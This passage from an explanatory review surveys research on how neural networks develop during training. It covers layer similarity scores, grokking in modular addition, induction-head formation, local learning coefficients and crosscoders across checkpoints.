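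| Score | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 50% | 44% |
| Linear CKA | 69% | 61% |
| ITDA | 88% | 89% |

Both older scores often fail to distinguish between layers of the same network, so they are weak evidence about small differences between layers. This doesn't undermine the broad order in which layers settle, which appears with all three scores.

### What a similarity score leaves out

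A high CKA score can come from the network's design instead of from learning, just as interpretability scores can be high for random models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models in pairs, using 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.864 between randomly initialised versions of the models and 0.612 between the trained ones. A second measure, based on which problems lay closest together in each model, also showed more similarity before training.

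These comparisons are between different models, so 0.864 is not the baseline for comparing a Pythia layer with its own final state. Each layer may need its own baseline. Among the trained models, the average was 0.875 in layers below the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 above it.

The natural baseline for a checkpoint study is each layer's similarity between step 0 and the final checkpoint. By this measure, a layer that starts at 0.7 and reaches 0.8 has changed much less than one that starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.8. Usama and Chang also cite earlier work showing that the ratio of inputs to dimensions can push CKA close to its maximum, so scores from layers of different widths may not be comparable.

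Researchers also can't compute similarity to the final checkpoint until training is over. During training, they can compare each checkpoint with the one before. If a layer is nearly identical in both, it may have settled, or it may be on a plateau like those in deep linear networks, with a rapid change still to come.

Similarity scores also don't show what a layer encodes. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracked which layers of a multilingual language model contained "expert" neurons, those most specific to particular concepts. At random initialisation, the first layer had the most, and its share had grown by step 1,000. By step 100,000, the number of expert neurons per layer decreased after the first layers to a minimum at layer 10, then rose to two separate peaks in higher layers. Later checkpoints differed only slightly. CKA could have shown that the layers changed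 between steps 1,000 and 100,000, but not that expert neurons had become more common in the upper layers.

### Can lower layers settle first and still need correction?

The bottom-up settling in these studies is compatible with backward feature correction. All the layers train together from the start, so by the time a lower layer settles, it has already received many corrections that depend on the weights above it. The two would conflict if the lower layers reached their final state before the upper layers had learned anything, but none of these studies shows that.

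Later corrections could also be too small for CKA to detect. In a layer with one feature, removing an unrelated signal a tenth as strong as the feature would raise the CKA score only from 0.99 to 1.

The results of freezing experiments are what we would expect if lower layers need feedback mainly early in training. Raghu and colleagues froze lower layers that had already trained alongside the upper ones, and accuracy improved. When Allen-Zhu and Li froze nine layers that had never trained with the layers above them, accuracy fell sharply. The networks and datasets were different, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to timing.

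Chen and colleagues controlled when each layer began to contribute by multiplying its update by a number that rose from 0 to 1 during training. The table shows their results for a 24-layer model with 350 million weights. In every row except the first, this number had reached 1 for all layers by step 24,000 of 60,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| How the layers' contributions rise | Perplexity |
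|---|---|
| Normal training, with every layer at full strength throughout | 15.21 |
| All rise from the start, lower layers fastest | 14.43 |
| All rise from the start at the same rate | 15.29 |
| All rise from the start, upper layers fastest | 15.65 |
| One layer rises at a time from the bottom, and the rest wait at 1/24 strength | 15.35 |
| One layer rises at a time from the bottom, and the rest wait at zero | 19.51 |

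Giving the lower layers a head start helped, but keeping the upper layers at zero in the meantime did a lot of harm. In the most successful schedule, the top layer was already at about 4% of its full strength when the bottom layer reached 100%. So lower layers can lead without finishing before the upper layers start.

The last row doesn't prove that the lower layers needed feedback from the upper layers. A layer whose output is multiplied by zero also receives no gradient, so the top layer couldn't start learning until step 23,000, and this delay alone might explain the poor result. A better test would train all the layers from the start but block the part of the lower layers' gradient that passes through the upper layers' attention steps and MLPs. The lower layers would still receive a learning signal directly through the residual stream. If they settled just as early but learned worse features,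 the blocked feedback must have been improving those features.

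## Modular addition: progress that the loss does not show

In a deep linear network, the weights can turn towards the right directions while the loss stays flat. A small transformer learning modular addition also makes progress during a plateau, and in this case researchers know what structure is forming.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network receives the two numbers and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers.

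There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, using the full training set at every step, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the others. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is an example of grokking.

The delay depends on limited data. The same kind of network generalised immediately when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, and when trained on 20% or less it had not generalised after 40,000 steps. Grokking also needed some pressure towards simpler solutions, which here came from weight decay, a method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

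### How the network adds

The trained network treats numbers as angles. At frequency k, the number n sits k × n / 113 turns around a circle. At frequency 14, for instance, 100 is at 12.39 turns, which is the same position as 140 degrees, and 50 is at 70 degrees. To add them, the network does the following:

1. The embedding stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle.
2. The attention step and the MLP combine these using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and a similar one for the sine. This gives the cosine and sine of 140 + 70 = 210 degrees.
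3. The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer. Each answer scores the cosine of the difference, which is 1 for a perfect match. At frequency 14, the number 37 sits at 210 degrees, so it scores 1.

One frequency isn't enough, because the wrong answer 29 sits at 213 degrees and scores almost as well. The network therefore repeats the calculation at five frequencies and adds the scores. If all five count equally, 100 + 50 gives:

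| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 36 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 29 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 21 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Only the correct answer is at the peak of all five waves.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by editing the network. The five cosines and five sines correspond to ten directions in the MLP's activations. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while deleting them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

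### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could look for it at earlier training steps. They wrote the network's output scores as a sum of waves, then removed some of the waves and measured the loss again.

The researchers computed restricted loss after removing everything except a constant and the waves at the five key frequencies. It is low if the circuit works, even if the rest of the network is still interfering with it. They computed excluded loss on the training pairs after removing only those waves. It is high if the network relies on the circuit and low if the network has memorised the answers.

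Excluded loss can rise while the training loss stays the same. Suppose, for example, that the correct answer to a training pair scores 10 and every other answer scores 0, which gives a loss of about 0.005. At first, all 10 points come from memorisation. Later, 5 come from memorisation and 5 from the circuit. The training loss is unchanged, but removing the circuit now leaves only 5 points, so the excluded loss has risen from 0.005 to about 0.56.

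In the real network, the two measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat and high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

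The circuit grew gradually over about 8,000 steps while the network still did badly on the test pairs. During this time, deleting all but the key frequencies made the network more accurate. Test accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised material that had been lowering it.

Nanda and colleagues think weight decay drives both changes, because the circuit can fit the training data with smaller weights than memorisation needs. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests the circuit didn't form.

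The boundaries between phases may differ in other networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks in which much of the cleanup happens while the loss is still driving training. Their test accuracy is already close to 100% when a final, very slow cleanup begins.

### Measures that need the answer first

Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies in the weights of the finished network, so someone watching the run for the first time could not have calculated either measure. Calculating each layer's similarity to the final checkpoint also requires the finished network.

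The frequencies found in one run can't be reused for the next either. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm but used three or four frequencies each, and one used 40, 44 and 53. All five networks had finished memorising by about step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

As a partial solution, Nanda and colleagues suggest calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and taking the highest. Researchers then don't need a list of the frequencies the network uses, but they still have to know that it will use waves. They also could not use the measures to predict when the jump would come. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually build progress measures this way, by working out the finished mechanism and then going back to the earlier checkpoints.

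Later work has found traces of the algorithm even earlier, but with the same limitation. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) took the timing of the waves from networks that could not yet generalise and used it to build idealised networks. In one case, accuracy rose from 0.4% to 95.8%. The idealised networks had the right kind of wave built in, so the result shows that the original weights contained useful timing information, but not that they contained a nearly finished circuit.

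### Looking for progress without knowing the solution

Since 2025, several groups have looked for signals that don't depend on the algorithm. One approach, from *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026), uses the answers to the test pairs. It divides the distance between activations for different answers by the spread among activations for the same answer. This ratio rises when the network starts to group pairs with the same answer, such as 100 + 50 and 30 + 7, which both equal 37 modulo 113.

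Golwala raised an alarm when the ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In eight runs of multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came 950 steps on average before the network reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs. In a single run of addition, it came 400 steps before that point. Accuracy may already have been rising during part of this lead, since the lead is measured to 95% accuracy rather than to the first improvement.

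In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea on several tasks, including addition modulo 113. They projected the final hidden activations onto fewer and fewer random dimensions and recorded the smallest number that kept the answers separable. For unseen inputs, between about 5% and 50% of the total improvement in this measure came before grokking began. This is evidence against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich explanation, in which the hidden features barely change before grokking.

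They also found a case where a late jump in test accuracy did not mean that good features had been forming beforehand. Earlier researchers had produced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights and training on only 1,000 images. In that network, the hidden activations got worse at separating the digits before the test accuracy rose.

The total size of the weights is a simpler signal and can be measured without test answers. It fell smoothly during circuit formation in Nanda and colleagues' network, but later results on its usefulness are mixed. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) studied addition modulo 37 and found that weight size gave a slightly earlier warning than the paper's new measure, which itself changed before test accuracy did. In Golwala's eight multiplication runs, an alarm based on weight size came 450 steps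 too late on average. That alarm required the weights to shrink by a quarter, so a more sensitive threshold might have done better.

### False alarms

A signal that comes before grokking is useful as a forecast only if it rarely appears in runs that never grok. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tested this in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* with a detector that used only the probabilities a network gave to the correct answers for 100 training examples. The detector fitted a simple linear model to how these probabilities changed over a short period and raised an alarm when the fit was unusually poor.

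The detector caught four of the five runs that grokked, with a median of 1,068 steps' warning. It also raised false alarms in six of the 12 runs that didn't grok. On a second set of runs with different random seeds, the same detector caught none.

The largest test, reported in Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), had more discouraging results. It compared forecasting methods on 466 runs of modular arithmetic and digit recognition. One method that needed no labels had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. When Howe tried it on new runs with the criteria fixed in advance, it raised false alarms and mostly detected the changes Howe had made to the training conditions.

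For the arithmetic tasks, no method kept false alarms to 5% or less. Some runs made real but hidden progress, building much of the relevant structure, yet never generalised. These runs showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before they suddenly generalised.

Howe had more success where earlier experiments had already shown what controlled the delay. On the digit task, a method based on that knowledge gave 12,400 steps of warning, even after the training conditions changed. But these networks had the same kind of setup that Chou and colleagues criticised, so the warnings may not have reflected improving features.

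Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, intervened in training instead of only measuring it. They mainly studied networks learning to decide whether two numbers had the same parity. They copied a network at many points during the plateau, briefly raised or lowered the weight decay in each copy, and recorded when the copy generalised.

One network fitted its training data by epoch 375 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and reached 95% test accuracy at epoch 9,625. Before about epoch 5,000, the changes in weight decay had no consistent effect. After that, a larger increase reliably made the copy generalise sooner, and a larger decrease made it generalise later. A version of restricted loss adapted to this task began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. The interventions therefore revealed a change that this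 hindsight measure did not show for thousands of epochs.

Lin and Wang had to know how each copy turned out, but not what algorithm the network used. Studying this one network required 3,310 copies. The method can show that something changed during a plateau, but researchers can't use it to detect the change during a first run.

Several general measures can detect hidden progress, since they change before test accuracy does. But without knowledge of the mechanism, none of them has reliably predicted grokking in modular arithmetic while keeping false alarms low.

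Grokking is also uncommon outside small artificial tasks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to find its standard form in realistic settings have failed.

### What one layer leaves out

Nanda and colleagues' main network has only one layer, so it can't show how features in later layers come to build on features in earlier ones. The circuit has an internal order, since the MLP uses the angles from the embedding and the output weights act on the MLP's results. But restricted and excluded loss are both computed from the final output scores, so they measure how well the whole circuit works and can't show which part formed first.

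The researchers also trained two-layer versions. They plotted the excluded loss for one of these, and it again changed fairly smoothly before grokking, although two-layer training was less stable. When they checked these networks for the addition algorithm, they examined the MLP activations only in the final layer, so the results don't show how the two layers came to divide the computation.

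## Induction heads: a two-layer mechanism and the stages around it

The smallest well-understood hierarchy in a language model spans two layers. It continues repeated patterns, such as "Captain Okafor" in the earlier example. A component in the lower layer records which token came before each token, and a component in the higher layer uses those records to find what followed "Captain" last time. Because researchers know what both components do, they can study how the two come to work together, which they could not do in the addition network because it has only one layer.

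### How two attention heads continue a pattern

Both components are attention heads. A transformer layer usually has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. For every token, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, which specifies what to search for; a key, which determines which queries the token matches; and a value, which contains the information to copy. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's residual stream.

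Suppose the text so far is A B C A:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity. The residual stream at B now records that this token is B and that the token before it was A.
2. In the second layer, an induction head at the final A produces a query for tokens that came after an A.
3. The key at B matches this query because of the mark from the first layer.
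4. The head copies B's value to the final A, which makes B more likely as the next token.

| Position | Token | Mark from the first layer | Matches "came after A"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | came after A | yes |
| 3 | C | came after B | no |
| 4 | A | came after C | no |

If the match score is 5 at position 2 and 0 at the other three, position 2 gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or about 98%, of the weight. Without the marks, all four scores would be equal and each position would get 25%.

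The same rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in training. A standard one-layer model can't implement it, because the key at B depends only on B and its position, not on A.

### An abrupt change early in training

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues tracked the formation of induction heads in 34 transformers. They identified these heads by showing each model a sequence of random tokens twice. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made that token more likely. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tokens, so the test isolates the copying rule.

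They also measured in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts when it has more preceding text. Their score is the gap between the loss on the 50th token of a passage and the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the gap was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there regardless of model size. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

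Induction heads appeared in the same period of training, and the loss briefly fell faster. One-layer models showed no such change, formed no induction heads and did little in-context learning.

The models' predictions changed as we would expect if these heads were responsible. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing repeats of "The Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

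Two interventions provide stronger evidence. In the first, Olsson and colleagues let each key mix in the previous token's key, which replaces the function of a previous-token head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In the second, they deleted heads from trained models and found that induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models.

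The case is weaker for large models because Olsson and colleagues did not delete heads from their full-scale models and had only about 15 checkpoints for each. These models may have learned to combine layers in general at that point, which would have made both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. Even if a score stays steady, different heads may be responsible for it by the end of training. Barez and colleagues cite later work in which induction heads turned into function vector heads, which came to dominate learning from a few examples in the prompt.

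Public checkpoints are too sparse to show much of this change. Pythia trains on 2.1 million tokens per step, so a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400 and contain only one checkpoint.

### Which part of the circuit causes the delay?

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) identified the parts that cause the delay by controlling them throughout training. The study used a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each training sequence had two handwritten characters with their labels, then a new copy of one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the network could not memorise them and had to look back at the labelled characters.

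The network first learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, which made it right half the time. After a long plateau, its accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

A calculation with three numbers shows how such a plateau can arise. Suppose a circuit works only if three parts do, so that its output is a × b × c, and the output should be 1. If all three start at 0.1, the correction to a is the error times b × c:

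| Parts already finished | Size of the first correction to a |
|---|---|
| none | 0.010 |
| c | 0.099 |
| b and c | 0.900 |

The same effect occurs in deep linear networks, but with two factors instead of three. When the other parts are finished, *a* has no plateau.

Singh and colleagues applied this idea to the real circuit with a method they call clamping. At every training step, they replaced the activations of chosen parts with what a finished circuit would produce, while the rest of the network learned normally:

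| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| where the first-layer head attends | everything else | similar |
| the whole first-layer part | matching and copying | a much sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
| copying | first-layer part and matching | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
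| first-layer part and copying | matching | nearly smooth |
| first-layer part and matching | copying | smooth |

The plateau therefore seems to come from three parts that depend on one another: marking each token with the previous one, matching the query to the mark, and copying the answer. Most earlier work focused on matching and treated copying as easy.

Singh and colleagues found that using more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the full circuit, so its loss curve alone could not have shown whether matching or copying caused the delay. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

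All eight heads in the second layer also became induction heads to some extent, with a lot of redundancy among them. Accuracy was about 98% when the researchers kept only the strongest head, and about the same when they deleted only that one. Deleting any other single head had almost no effect, so a researcher who deleted heads one at a time could wrongly conclude that most did nothing.

### The local learning coefficient

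Researchers must already know the circuit to use clamping, but not to use the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC measures how complex a network's current solution is, based on the shape of the loss around its weights. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions.

To define it, take weights at a local minimum of the loss and choose a small tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume shrinks roughly as

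V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (Some minima need an extra factor that depends on the logarithm of 1/ε.) With two weights, the volume is an area:

| Loss near the minimum | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.0314 | 0.000314 | 1 |
| 100w₁² + w₂² | 0.00314 | 0.0000314 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 0.371 | 0.0371 | ½ |

In the first two rows, dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the area by 100, so λ is 1. Making the valley steeper changes the area but not how fast it shrinks as the tolerance falls. In the third row, the area shrinks only by a factor of 10, the square root of 100, so λ is ½.

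Once it has learned its task, the two-weight network from the start of training also has an LLC of ½, the same as an ordinary valley with one weight. Its loss is ½(w₂w₁ − 1)², which is zero whenever the weights multiply to 1. These perfect solutions form a curve, and the low-loss region is a strip around it. Near w₁ = w₂ = 1, the strip is about 0.2 wide at a tolerance of 0.01 and 0.02 wide at a tolerance of 0.0001.

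Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint's weights w\*, a sampler takes many small random steps, with one pull towards lower loss and another back towards w\*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at w\*)

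Here nβ controls how strongly the sampling favors low loss. The estimate is high when the loss rises quickly in most directions, because the sampled points then have higher losses, and low when many directions barely change the loss. With nβ = 100 and no pull back to the start, the average excess loss would be 0.01 for w₁² + w₂² and 0.005 for w₁⁴ + w₂⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives the correct values of 1 and ½.

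### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC in a two-layer language model with about three million weights and no MLPs, trained on part of the Pile. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve was briefly flat.

The reason for using flat points comes from Bayesian learning, in which every setting of the weights has a probability that changes as more data arrive. Watanabe showed that after n examples, the most probable region of weights is approximately the one with the lowest value of n × loss + λ × ln n. Compare a simple solution that has a loss of 0.5 and an LLC of 10 with a complex one that has a loss of 0.4 and an LLC of 50:

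| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 745 |
| 3,230 | 1,696 | 1,696 |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 4,461 |

The simple solution is more probable until about 3,230 examples, after which the complex one is. Hoogland and colleagues expected ordinary training to behave similarly, pausing briefly near one solution before moving to the next.

They found five stages, then looked for changes in the network that coincided with them:

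| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and begins to use position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | no significant change found |

In this model, the lower part of the circuit became recognisable before the upper part. Training on text may favour this order because information about the previous token already helps to predict common three-token sequences. In Singh and colleagues' task, random labels removed most of that benefit.

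However, the circuit began to form before either kind of head was recognisable. During stage 2, the heads in the two layers that later made up the circuit began to write to and read from shared directions in the residual stream, thousands of steps before the usual tests could detect an induction head. At that point, neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs showed any measurable sign of the circuit.

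The LLC fell during stage 3, which suggests that the solution became simpler while previous-token heads were forming. Hoogland and colleagues don't know why. The example above and the theory of deep linear networks, which learn one mode after another, both explain a rise in the LLC, but neither fully explains a fall.

Stages 1 to 4 appeared in all five training runs, which started from different random weights. In three of the runs, stage 5 split into two, but the estimates late in training were too noisy to support any conclusion.

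The same method found five stages in a second transformer, trained to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. Standard measures of the loss's curvature detected only one of the four boundaries between these stages.

A single LLC for the whole network can't show which part changed. Barez and colleagues describe a follow-up in which researchers allowed only one head's weights to vary at a time. Heads with similar functions had similar LLC curves. The researchers also found a new group of heads that specialised in multigrams, which are common sets of tokens that may have other tokens between them. These heads tended to have higher LLCs than heads that implemented a simple rule such as induction.

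### Susceptibilities and the "body plan"

A susceptibility measures how one part of a network relates to one prediction. The sampler again makes small random changes around a checkpoint, and researchers measure how changes to a single head affect the model's overall loss and its loss on one token. The susceptibility is minus the covariance between the rise in overall loss and how much more the token's loss rises than the overall loss.

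Suppose the sampler makes three changes to a head:

| Change | Rise in overall loss | Rise in loss on token 1 | Rise in loss on token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Susceptibility | | −0.013 | 0.013 |

Damaging the head hurts the prediction of token 1 more than it hurts most other predictions, so the head probably supports that prediction, and the susceptibility for token 1 is negative. The same damage makes token 2 more likely, so the head probably suppresses it, and the susceptibility for token 2 is positive.

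In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated susceptibilities for all 16 heads of Hoogland and colleagues' model, giving each token in its context a list of 16 numbers. They mapped these lists at four checkpoints using UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in fewer dimensions, and coloured each token by type, such as word endings, numbers or repeated patterns.

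At step 900, the map was long and thin, with about 99% of the variation along a single axis. This axis separated tokens that nearly all the heads supported from tokens that nearly all of them suppressed. The colours were mixed at this step and still mixed at step 9,000. By step 17,500, when the induction circuit had formed, the map was thicker and repeated patterns had separated from word endings. The second axis's share of the variation among repeated patterns had risen from 2.3% to 6.4%.

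Wang and colleagues also found an unexpected structure. By step 9,000, a group of spaces and line breaks had split off from the other tokens, and it later rejoined the main body as a "spacing fin". Tokens further out along the fin generally followed longer runs of spaces, so the model had apparently learned to count spaces. Researchers do not yet know which heads do this or how.

Four training runs produced similar maps, even though different heads performed the same functions across runs. The maps can therefore be used to compare runs without matching individual heads between networks. But UMAP can distort distances, and the fin may be prominent because the tokeniser often treated spaces as separate tokens.

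### Examples that help at one stage and harm at another

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of sampling to measure how giving one training example more weight would change the loss on another. The measure is minus the covariance between the two losses as the sampler moves around a checkpoint. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, the value is negative, so one example helps the model learn the other.

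The theory predicts that this influence is strongest when the network is changing from one solution to another. Suppose the two solutions' losses differ by 2 on each of two examples. If the sampler spends a share p of its time near one solution, switching between the two adds p(1 − p) × 2 × 2 to the covariance. That is 1 when the time is evenly split, but about 0.04 when p is 1%.

Lee and colleagues first tested this on the kind of deep linear network that Saxe and colleagues had solved. The "dog" example helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered it when the network began to separate mammals from birds. The influence peaked when the hidden activations for the two groups moved apart. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern, and briefly removing an example did the most damage when its measured influence was highest.

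In the 14-million-weight Pythia model, the influence between opening and closing brackets was helpful very early in training but soon became harmful, as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence between tokens in repeated patterns strengthened from about step 128 until step 30,000, then weakened.

To follow the induction heads more closely, Lee and colleagues trained their own version and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. The influence between repeated sequences rose sharply as the heads formed. The standard induction score began to rise slightly earlier, so influence was not an earlier sign of their formation in this case.

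In a final experiment, Lee and colleagues tested whether the timing of extra weight on repeated patterns matters. They trained copies of a three-million-parameter model from the same starting parameters, on the same data in the same order. In each copy, tokens in repeated patterns counted four times as much during one 500-step window. Induction heads formed at about step 7,000 in the unmodified model. When the window began at step 4,000 or 5,000, they formed sooner, as early as step 5,000. Extra weight before step 2,000 delayed the heads or prevented them from forming properly. Because all the copies had the same starting parameters, the experiment doesn't show how much the best window varies between runs.

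### Does a theory of Bayesian learning apply to ordinary training?

Bayesian learning spreads probability over all possible weights, while gradient descent follows a single path. Watanabe's formula describes what happens as the number of examples grows, not the number of training steps. Lee and colleagues say the main theoretical gap in their work is the missing link between the two kinds of learning.

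The LLC is also defined only at a local minimum, and a network partway through training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates at these checkpoints by pulling the sampler strongly back towards its starting point, but they consider it an open question why the method works there.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent defence. It treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as its own small Bayesian model, so the sampler only has to describe the network at that checkpoint, whether or not gradient descent reached it by a Bayesian process. The paper also cites earlier tests in which the estimators recovered known information about the loss.

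They also studied a transformer with 15 million weights that learned to generate random grids in which an unbroken path of filled cells ran from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids would make this rule easier to learn, and models retrained on more of these grids did learn it faster. In a second network, which simulated colliding particles, a susceptibility changed sign as the network became able to handle collisions.

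These results show that the measurements can be useful. They don't show that training moves between solutions for the reason Watanabe's formula gives.

The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. If its steps are too large, the estimate can explode, and if they are too small, it may not settle. If the pull toward the sampler's starting point is too weak, the sampler can escape to a better solution. Settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier points in training.

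A strong pull also makes the LLC estimate depend on curvature, even when the true LLC doesn't. For a single weight w with a loss of aw², the true LLC is ½ for any positive a. But with nβ at about 22 and a pull of 100, the values Hoogland and colleagues give for their language model, the formula produces about 0.15 if a is 1 and 0.41 if a is 10. A rise in the estimate could therefore come partly from an increase in curvature. Curvature can't explain the whole pattern in their linear-rule model, though, because the LLC estimates and the curvature of the loss sometimes moved in opposite directions there.

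Setting the stage boundaries involves further choices, including how far apart to space the checkpoints, how much to smooth the curve and how flat it must be at a boundary. Hoogland and colleagues reply that once these are fixed, a program can find the boundaries without human judgement. Lee and colleagues report that their main results changed little across the settings they tried.

All these networks are tiny by current standards. Estimating the LLC throughout one run of the three-million-weight language model took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, although a less demanding version for the repeat runs took about two hours on Google's specialised chips. Hoogland and colleagues found that the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Barez and colleagues note that the version for individual heads requires a lot of computation and that researchers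 have demonstrated it only on toy models. Even with enough computing power, Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce separate stages in the LLC of a whole network.

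## Features followed across the checkpoints of a language model

An LLC curve can show that a network changed without showing which features appeared. A sparse autoencoder shows individual features, but only at a single checkpoint. To follow a feature through training, researchers have to recognise it at different checkpoints, which is difficult.

### Why separate dictionaries don't line up

The obvious way to follow features across checkpoints is to train a sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint and compare the resulting dictionaries of features. The features in each dictionary are numbered arbitrarily, like the units of separately trained networks, so a program must first match them one to one, maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs.

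Pairing works only if the dictionaries contain the same features, and often they don't, even when the network hasn't changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order. Each had 32,768 features, and only their random starting weights differed. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% with larger dictionaries for Llama 3 8B.

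Many of the unshared features look genuine. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words and pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. Each dictionary probably lacks some readable features that another would contain.

Suppose a researcher trains separate autoencoders on steps 1,000 and 2,000 and finds that 42% of their features match. The model could have changed a lot between those steps or not at all. The researcher can't settle this by subtracting a fixed baseline, because Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between autoencoders trained on the same model depends on the size of the dictionary, the length of training and the type of autoencoder.

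### One dictionary for all the checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single set of features for several checkpoints together. For a given token, let aₜ be the layer's activation at checkpoint t. The crosscoder first computes one list of feature strengths from all the checkpoints:

f = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ + b)

It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation separately:

âₜ = Dₜf + cₜ

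Each checkpoint has its own encoder Eₜ and decoder Dₜ, but they all share the list f. The function σ sets weak values to zero, and b and cₜ are learned constants. Column i of Dₜ, written dₜᵢ, is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t. Training minimises

Σₜ ‖aₜ − âₜ‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ × ‖dₜᵢ‖)

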